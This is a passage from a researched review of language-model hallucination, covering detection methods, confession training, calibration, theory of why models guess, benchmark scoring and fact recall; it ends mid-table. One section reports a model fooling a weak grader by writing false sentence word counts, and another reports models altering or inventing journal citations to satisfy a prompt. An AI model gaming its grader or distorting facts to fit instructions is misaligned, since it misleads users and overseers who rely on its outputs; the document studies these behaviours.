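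Cheng and colleagues then compared eight detection methods across several models, sets of questions and styles of reasoning. AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%), which is only a modest majority and doesn't show how large the drops were. The effect varied by type of detector, and methods that ask a model to judge an answer worsened most. In one example, a model gave the wrong title for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. When its reasoning cited sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, which it had not consulted, its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

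Methods that compare several answers worked better, because the model occasionally gave the right title, *The Kentuckian*, when asked many times. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 and scores based on token probabilities or attention were close to chance. But semantic entropy could take two hours to check a text of about a thousand tokens. It also failed in some cases where the model kept repeating the same false claim, which made the answers look more consistent than correct ones.

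### Why confessions miss honest mistakes

OpenAI has tried training models to report their own failures. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that lists what it was supposed to do and whether it did it. Training rewards the confession only for honesty and leaves the reward for the original answer unchanged, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a failure.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number after each sentence even when the count was wrong, which fooled the weak model that graded the letters. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. Over the course of training, these confessions became almost perfectly accurate, even though the same weak model graded them.

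Confession training works because admitting to a trick is easier than inventing a cover story, but this doesn't apply to a fact the model has misremembered. If the model confidently recalls the wrong author for a paper, an honest confession will still report the answer as correct. The grader can't correct this without the right author's name, which confession training doesn't provide. Barak and colleagues found that confessions fail more often when the original failure came from confusion than when the model misbehaved intentionally. Confessions should be more useful for guesses that the model has recognised as guesses.

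### Bending facts to fit the question

A model can also check its answer against the user's instructions. The instructions are in the prompt, so the model can compare its answer with them directly, but it may get facts wrong in order to follow them. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. This was hard to satisfy because much of the best-known work in computer science appears at conferences. The prompt required the models to fill in every detail and gave them no way to say they didn't know.

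The table classifies the 250 references in each condition. The last row is the number left after subtracting the other rows, and some of those references contain smaller errors.

| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 75% | 13% | 66% | 26% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 5% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
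| Invented paper | 8% | 11% | 6% | 12% |
| Real journal article | 12% | 65% | 21% | 49% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.2 and Gemini broke the rule much less often, but the share of altered and invented references rose from 13% to 22% for GPT-5.2 and 25% for Gemini. For example, a paper on a forecasting model called Autoformer appeared at a conference, but was cited as an article in a journal that never published it, with a made-up issue and page numbers. Such errors are easy to miss because anyone who searches for the title will find a real paper.

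Niimi describes the result as a trade of honest violations for distortions. That is true of some references, but the last row shows that reasoning also helped the models find many more real journal articles. For GPT-5.2, invented references rose only from 20 to 27, which could be due to chance. The models also had to give at least ten articles, so the study doesn't show what they would do if they could give fewer.

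### Better statements of confidence

Reasoning can also improve a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason. Each model answered a question and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons.

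Reasoning improved confidence estimates even on factual questions, where it had little effect on accuracy. On TriviaQA, GLM-4 was right 81% of the time and its reasoning version 82%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.9 with reasoning, and the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.68 to 0.78. On a harder set of factual questions, the reasoning version was less accurate than GLM-4, but its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better.

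This result seems to differ from the finding that a chain of thought hides errors because of what the chains contain. Yoon and colleagues show a model working out which Athenian statesman made a particular reform. Its confidence in Cleisthenes fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected Pericles. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as their chains went on, and got worse when the researchers removed this exploration of alternatives. The other models' chains mostly argue for a single answer, and their calibration did not improve and sometimes got worse. Most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested were of this kind.

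Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found similar evidence in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When the model answered factual questions without thinking, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66. With about 220 tokens of thinking, this rose to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. Semantic entropy calculated from ten short answers had an AUROC of 0.89. Both methods let the model produce alternatives, either within one chain of thought or in separate answers.

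Podolak and Verma then gave the chains to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and had it work out DeepSeek's answer and confidence from the text alone. With long chains, its estimates identified errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.85. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no direct access to its uncertainty and has to write out the alternatives first. The study covered one model and 270 questions. DeepSeek's score of 0.66 without thinking is also already better than chance. Other researchers have found signs of uncertainty inside networks before they answer, so the information may be there in a form that the model can't easily put into words.

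A model with better confidence scores may still answer when it should abstain, and the scores are far from perfect. On the harder set of factual questions in Yoon's study, the reasoning models' confidence differed from their accuracy by about 20 to 29 points on average, and their AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.76.

### Errors that thinking can catch

Thinking can correct a factual error when the model knows something that contradicts its first answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both people, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a question might offer a choice between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi and end by stating that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still choose Einstein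 because it has so often seen his name next to the theory.

The researchers also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. This let them distinguish questions where the model knew both facts from those where it didn't. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices with little or no thinking and then with more thinking:

| | Both facts known | At least one fact not known |
|---|---|---|
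| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 39.7 → 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 6.0 | 41.3 → 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9 → 6.3 | 34.5 → 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 → 2.6 | 19.0 → 27.3 |

Thinking removed more than 80% of Claude's and DeepSeek's errors on questions where they knew both facts, but about a third or less where they didn't. GPT-5.2 and Gemini made about as many errors with thinking as without it when they knew both facts, and more errors with it when they didn't. Gemini's results need particular caution because it helped write the questions and missed one of the separate facts on fewer than 90 of them. The questions in each group also differ slightly with and without thinking, because thinking changed which facts the models got right.

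A model can have the information it needs and still answer wrongly. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Four leading models got between 3.6% and 36.4% of 500 everyday choices of this kind wrong.

The errors about scientists were also hard to detect from the model's own behaviour. In tests on a small Llama model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, because the wrong answers were often confident and consistent. A separate checking program reached 0.99 when Hu and colleagues gave it the full profiles of both scientists, because it could check the answers against a source the model didn't have.

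## September 2025 to 2026: the statistical explanation of guessing

Thinking and checking can't supply a fact that a model never learned, but the model could still say that it doesn't know instead of making up a date. Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and colleagues have argued that ordinary pre-training produces such guesses even when every training document is true, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. In 2026, two other researchers proved that a model with limited memory can do best by confidently accepting some false statements, even after seeing every true one.

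### Facts that follow no rule

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, because people often write such sentences. But if a program with the same skill writes such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, and a good predictor has to assign some probability to many plausible events that never happened.

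Kalai and Vempala call facts like these arbitrary because no rule lets a reader work out whether an unfamiliar one is true. A birthday is arbitrary in this sense, but the statement that 572 is less than 120,523 is not, because a model that has learned how numbers work can judge it without having seen it before.

How many arbitrary facts a model invents depends on how many it didn't see in training. To estimate how many it didn't see, Kalai and Vempala used a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 examples, each giving one person's birthday. Well-known people appear many times, but 2,000 of the examples are about people who appear only once. The singleton rate is the share of examples about people who appear only once, which here is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%.

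The chance that the next example from the same source will concern someone new is about 20%, because 20% of the 10,000 examples concern a person who appears only once. If we hide one of the 10,000 at random, the person in it is missing from the other 9,999 only if that person appeared once. The next example is in almost the same position, so about the same percentage applies. With 10,000 examples, this Good-Turing estimate is within about six percentage points of the true figure at least 99% of the time.

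A model that predicts this source well must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays of people who don't appear in its training data. It has no information about which dates are right, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements. This is why Kalai and Vempala concluded that a calibrated model should hallucinate in at least roughly 20% of the statements it generates.

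The number of people whose birthdays appear only once helps estimate how many others the training data left out. This doesn't mean models get facts wrong when they have seen them only once. The model might remember all 2,000 of those birthdays perfectly.

The first version of the argument greatly simplified the problem by assuming that each document contained at most one fact and that the model wrote without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, notes that a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, which would include true statements.

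### From writing to judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 paper that used Kalai's birthday as an example, extended the argument to prompts, abstentions and many other kinds of error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

Their main step was to compare writing a statement with the apparently easier task of judging one. Suppose we divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and the training data contain only valid texts. We then make a test in which half the items come from the training source and half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. A judge has to say whether each item is valid.

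Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a text if the probability that it would write that text is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem then connects its performance in the two roles:

err ≥ 2 × err(judge) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- *err* is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- *err(judge)* is the share of test items that the model judges wrongly.
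- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts that it would accept and how often those same texts occur in the training source.

A model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates an equal probability. Since 1/365 is less than 1/364, the model rejects every date, including the right one. As a judge, it classifies every error correctly and every valid item incorrectly, so err(judge) is 0.5. It accepts nothing, so *δ* is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

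The proof deals separately with the texts that the model accepts and those it rejects. Each error has a probability of 1/(2|*E*|) of appearing in the test. The model writes each error it accepts with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as high. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the judging error rate.

Suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up 30% of what the training source produces. Only half the test comes from that source, so these texts add 15 percentage points to the judging error rate. If the model is calibrated, it also writes rejected texts about 30% of the time. Very little of this output can be valid, because each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and there are only |*V*| valid texts. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is again about twice the contribution to the judging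 error rate.

The result depends on *δ* being small. Kalai and colleagues expect this after pre-training because, if a model gave the texts it accepts too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training should make that correction. On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning.

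### How large is the minimum?

If a person never appears in the training data, nothing the model has learned can separate the right birthday from the wrong ones, and its judgements about that person are on average no better than a coin toss. Combining this with the Good-Turing estimate gives the following bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

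Here *sr* is the singleton rate, *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* accounts for random variation in which examples are in the training data.

In our example, the bound on errors should be about 20% less some small terms. But with only 10,000 examples, one of these terms is far from small:

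| | 10,000 examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples about people seen once | 2,000 | 20 million |
| Singleton rate | 20% | 20% |
| Subtracted for the number of wrong answers | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Subtracted for chance | 90 points | 1.5 points |
| Guaranteed minimum, before subtracting *δ* | none | 18% |

The theorem guarantees nothing for the small collection, although the Good-Turing estimate of 20% is still reasonable. The rate it guarantees for the large collection is close to the singleton rate.

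Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on the error rate can't be raised much. They describe a perfectly calibrated model that remembers every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, meaning that 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2025) that largely support the predicted relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

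Including many examples of "I don't know" in the training text would not by itself solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for such examples. A model that imitates this text learns how often people abstain on a given question, which isn't the same as learning to abstain when it hasn't learned the answer itself.

### Tests that reward a guess

The argument so far concerns base models. The theorem also allows for a model that makes no errors because it answers "I don't know" to everything. If the training text always gives a date, that model's *δ* is 1, which makes the bound useless. Post-training can move a model in this direction by teaching it to abstain, but finished chatbots still guess, and that needs a separate explanation.

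The second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the way researchers score models encourages guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, guessing raises a model's average score, for the same reason that it raises the average reward under a right-or-wrong reward in reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions a fairly good answer containing a hallucination may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

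OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates the problem with two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table show the scores per 100 questions if each wrong answer had cost one or three points:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
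| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got two more right and 49 more wrong. A ranking based on accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead by two points and hide how much more often it hallucinated. OpenAI trained the two models differently, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of scoring.

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for errors and telling the model how many. Suppose a model has a probability *c* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. Its average score for answering is

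*c* − (1 − *c*)*L*

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if this is positive. To make the break-even point fall at a chosen confidence threshold *t*, we set *t* − (1 − *t*)*L* equal to zero, which gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, the penalty for a wrong answer must be 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, and one of 90% requires 9. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%, but the *Nature* version has 3.

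Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question, and to do so in the main tests already used to rank models. A cautious model could then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the questions included the scoring rule, which suggests that o4-mini's earlier lead came from its greater tendency to guess.

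They also tested what happens when a developer adds a simple safeguard. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table gives percentages of all 4,326 questions without and with the safeguard. I have derived the shares of wrong answers from the published scores:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
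| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and more than two thirds of each model's errors, but it made the models look worse when ranked by accuracy. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the models used the second answer to choose a better guess instead of abstaining.

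This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason chatbots guess, because nobody has measured how much the scores influence developers' decisions. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it answered slightly fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than o4-mini, so a developer can evidently accept a few less correct answers in exchange for far fewer wrong ones.

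### Errors about facts that were in the training data

The singleton argument doesn't predict mistakes on facts that occur often. Country capitals, for example, appear in so many documents that their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The argument also doesn't apply to spelling and grammar, because they follow patterns that a model can learn.

More seriously, the argument doesn't explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors want people to find their work, so the title of even an uncited paper usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala noted in 2023 that few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, and suggested that models might lack the capacity to store them all.

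The *Nature* version likewise suggests that models may make these errors because of how they represent such facts. A model can be unable to use information in its training data. A program that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "his mind" or "her mind", because the "he" or "she" came too early in the sentence. It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Counting letters is difficult for modern models for a similar reason, since they receive words as tokens rather than letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Reasoning could fix that mistake because the prompt contained the letters.

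The singleton argument also doesn't explain why a model would repeat one wrong date with confidence. The ideal calibrated model gives every possible birthday of an unknown person the same probability, so it would produce a different date almost every time. Comparing several answers would easily show that it was guessing.

### What a model does when memory is short

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation that could cover both gaps. They consider a model that has seen every true fact in training and only has to recognise which claims are true. Any claim it hasn't seen is false, so it never has to guess about missing facts. With unlimited memory, it could judge every claim correctly. Guo and Li ask what it should do if its memory is too small.

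If 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit product codes are genuine, an exact list of them takes about 31 bits per code, by my calculation. A model that has room for only ten bits per genuine code could store about 3,000 of them exactly and leave out the rest. It would never accept a false code, but it would reject about 70% of the genuine ones.

Alternatively, the model could store a rough ten-bit fingerprint of each of the 10,000 genuine codes. It would then accept all of them, but also about one in 1,024 false codes, whose fingerprints happen to match. On average this is a much better result, since the model is right about every genuine code and 99.9% of the false ones. But there are so many false codes that it would still accept nearly ten billion of them.

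Computer scientists have used this trade-off since 1970 in the Bloom filter, which starts as a row of switches, all off. To store an item, the filter runs it through several fixed scrambling formulas, each of which picks one switch to turn on. To check an item, the filter applies the same formulas and accepts the item only if all the switches they pick are on. Stored items always pass, but an item that was never stored can also pass if other items have turned on all the same switches.

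Guo and Li proved a general limit on this kind of memory. When true claims are very rare among plausible ones, a model needs at least

KL(*μ*(true) ‖ *μ*(false))

bits per fact. The two *μ*s are the distributions of the confidence scores that the model gives to true and false claims, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second. If the two were identical, the divergence would be zero and the model would need no memory, but its scores would be useless. This is called a rate-distortion theorem, because it relates the amount of memory to the errors that result from compression.

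They then worked out the best scores under log loss, a standard training penalty that becomes very large when a model is confidently wrong. One might expect the best model to give doubtful claims a middling score, so that a user could ignore them. In fact, it gives every true claim the same high score, gives exactly that score to a small share *q* of the false claims, and gives all the others zero. The memory required is

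bits per fact = log₂(1/*q*)

so ten bits give the *q* of 1/1,024 in our example, and each further bit halves it. A stricter confidence threshold can't remove the false claims that the model accepts, because their scores are the same as those of the true ones.

Even a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand can lead to errors often, because a question can have many wrong answers. Suppose someone asks such a model for the birthday of a person it has no record of. If each of the 365 dates has an independent 1 in 1,024 chance of looking like a stored fact, there is a 30% chance that at least one will. The model would then have a specific date and no sign that it was wrong.

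Guo and Li tested the prediction on small networks that learned to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As the theorem predicts, the networks scored some false strings as high as true ones. In the network with one parameter per string, the memory implied by the scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum. Giving true strings more weight in training made the networks recognise them more reliably but also accept many more false ones.

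They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model, on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). The results were 14 to 22% above the minimum. Pre-training made the fine-tuning faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off.

These experiments match the theory well, but the networks learned to judge strings, whereas a chatbot has to produce an answer. The theory also averages over random false claims, and people's questions aren't random. It is uncertain how much the largest models lack the capacity to store rare facts, especially since Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored most of the ones they were tested on. But Guo and Li point out that a model may devote only a small part of its capacity to such facts, because language and reasoning patterns help it more in training.

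### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala wrote that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. A system could consist of a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be far less useful than a chatbot. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the 2025 paper that recognizing its own limits may be easier for a smaller model. A model that learned no Māori can decline any question in Māori, but one that learned a little has to work out whether it learned enough to answer.

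Other researchers have proved stronger results. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, is one of a group of papers that, according to Guo and Li, treat language models as computable functions. No computable function can solve certain problems in general, such as deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, so a language model must fail on some questions. But it could fail by abstaining, and the proofs don't explain why a model gets an ordinary birthday wrong.

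Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied a trade-off between accuracy and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. This is a serious limitation for a model meant to produce every true statement, but a chatbot doesn't need to do that, and users would presumably prefer omissions to errors. Karpowicz (2025) similarly proved that a model can't eliminate hallucination while keeping certain other desirable properties.

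Kalai and Vempala's bound is more informative than most claims that errors are inevitable because it estimates how often they should occur. One such claim is that a language model will eventually write a false string because it gives almost every string some probability. Kalai and Vempala observe that this matters little if the probability is tiny.

The limit in Guo and Li's theorem is harder to avoid by abstaining, because the theorem covers any procedure that accepts some claims and rejects others. As the number of plausible claims grows without limit, a model that never accepts a false one must either have unlimited memory or reject everything. With a finite number of claims, the memory needed is finite, such as the 31 bits per product code in our example. A database can meet that requirement, and so can a model that looks facts up instead of remembering them.

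The 2025 paper also has critics. In *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, Abbott responded to OpenAI's summary with "I don't buy it." Guo and Li object that the calibration assumption requires a model to give some probability to facts it has never seen, so the theory doesn't cover a model that can treat everything unfamiliar as false. Their objection is fair, but it applies only to the first half of the paper. The second half doesn't depend on calibration, and its arithmetic is hard to dispute.

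The two theories imply different limits on what better scoring could achieve. If most errors are a calibrated model's guesses, spread over many possible answers, the model already represents its uncertainty and post-training only has to teach it to act on that. If a model has too little memory, it can't distinguish some false claims from facts, and any penalty that makes it abstain on those claims will also make it reject true ones. Real models probably make both kinds of error, since comparing several answers to the same question catches many hallucinations but misses those that a model confidently repeats.

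## Early 2026: what thinking can recover from memory

A model may answer a question wrongly even though the fact is stored in its weights. In early 2026, two studies by overlapping teams at Google Research and Israeli universities measured how often this happens and how much a chain of thought helps. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered about half of the facts that the models had stored but could not produce directly, and it helped with few of the facts they had not stored.

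### Right answers that a model never gives

An earlier study had already found signs of such unused knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each one, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right answer if it had not come up. They then measured how well different scores ranked the answers:

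*K* = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The example includes two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability that Gemma 2 9B would write each answer ranked only three pairs correctly, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". P(True), the model's own judgement of each answer, ranked five correctly. A probe of the model's internal activity ranked all eight correctly, even though the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

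Across all the questions, the probe's average *K* was 40% higher than that of the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge.

Hidden knowledge is of limited use in deciding when to abstain, because some answer always ranks first, even if all of them are wrong. The probe gave the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465, so a rule to answer only when the score is above 0.5 would have rejected it along with all the wrong answers.

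### Testing storage and recall separately

A probe needs access to a network's internal activity, which companies rarely give. Calderon and colleagues devised a test that uses only a model's answers, and applied it to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their dataset, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

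To test whether a model has encoded this fact, they give it the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and have it continue. They also give it the same text followed by a direct question. The model must respond to both without thinking, so that it has little chance to work out the name.

Four ordinary questions test recall without the article. Two ask who the bassist is, in different words, and two give Paterson's name and ask for the band. The last four of the ten questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

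The model answers every question eight times. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right on *either* encoding task. It counts as known only if more than half are right on *all four* recall questions. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles, shown here as percentages of all facts:

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
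|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Larger models mainly encoded more facts. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to the 27-billion-parameter one, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

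The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered all four correctly for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, and both direct questions for 83%. So for about half of the encoded facts that counted as not recalled, GPT-5 could still answer both direct questions, such as naming a band's bassist, and had trouble only with questions such as naming the bassist's band.

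The encoding test may also count some facts as encoded when they aren't, because a model might infer the missing name from the article text, which averages 116 words. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

The bigger limitation is that the facts come from Wikipedia. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and even its least popular pages cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article. We therefore shouldn't expect the figure of 95 to 98% to hold for facts such as who wrote a medical paper with six citations. Even very large models did badly in Li's tests on obscure computer scientists, which suggests that much of that material really is missing from the models' memory.

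### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was mostly in recall:

| | Popular | Rare | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

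Readers usually took the 2022 studies as evidence that models never learned rare facts, which may well have been true of the models of the time. The small Gemma 3 4B encoded only 43% of the facts in WikiProfile, and the gap between how many popular and rare facts it encoded was much larger than Gemini's. As models grew, the problem seems to have shifted from missing knowledge to poor recall, at least for facts found in Wikipedia.

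Recall also depends on whether a question follows the order in which the fact was written. Berglund and colleagues had found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't supply A when given B, which they named the reversal curse. GPT-5, without thinking, recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. In the multiple-choice versions, however, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier, so the models could often recognize an answer that they could not produce.

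By contrast, rewording the questions had little effect. Success rates were similar for questions that copied the article's phrasing and conversational ones, with no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

### What thinking recovers

In the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. For unencoded facts, Calderon and colleagues report 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. Their table of profiles fits the wider range better, since it implies about 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for GPT-5 mini. The percentages for unencoded facts are rough for the best models because there are so few such facts. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40, and thinking recovered perhaps six of them.

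Suppose a model without thinking fails on 100 questions, and that it has encoded the answers to 60 of them. If thinking recovers half of the encoded facts and a tenth of the others, the result is:

| | Encoded | Not encoded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed without thinking | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Recovered by thinking | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Still failed | 30 | 36 | 66 |

Thinking removes a third of the failures, and facts the model hasn't encoded now make up 55% of those that remain, up from 40%. For GPT-5 on WikiProfile, that share rose from about an eighth to a quarter. The prompt in these tests asked only for an answer, so most of the remaining failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

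When the models trained to reason could think before answering questions that need no reasoning, they got at least one of eight answers right on more questions, and they also got nearly all eight right on more questions. More varied answers could explain the first improvement but not the second, so variety can't be the main cause. Gemma 3 models, which were only told to think step by step, found more right answers but gave them less consistently. The benefit may therefore depend on training, though these model families also differ in many other ways.

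Alternatively, the model may deduce the answer from other things it knows. For example, it might guess that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk because the band and the club were both from Manchester. Calderon and colleagues think deduction explains less of the gains than recall does, because each question concerns a single stated fact and the gains are mostly on facts the model has encoded. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a model that never encoded a fact about Oasis probably lacks the related facts too, so deduction would also fail more often on unencoded facts.

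### Filler text and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested what the chain of thought contributes, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights. They tested the models on two sets of 1,000 questions: SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and a sample from EntityQuestions with the same four kinds of question as the Volvo example.

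They first measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Thinking raised this share for all three models on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were fewer than 100 of them.

To separate the effect of a chain of thought's length from that of its content, the researchers replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains with the sentence "Let me think," repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were right. The last column leaves out a few dozen questions for technical reasons.

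| | No thinking | Filler text | Normal thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
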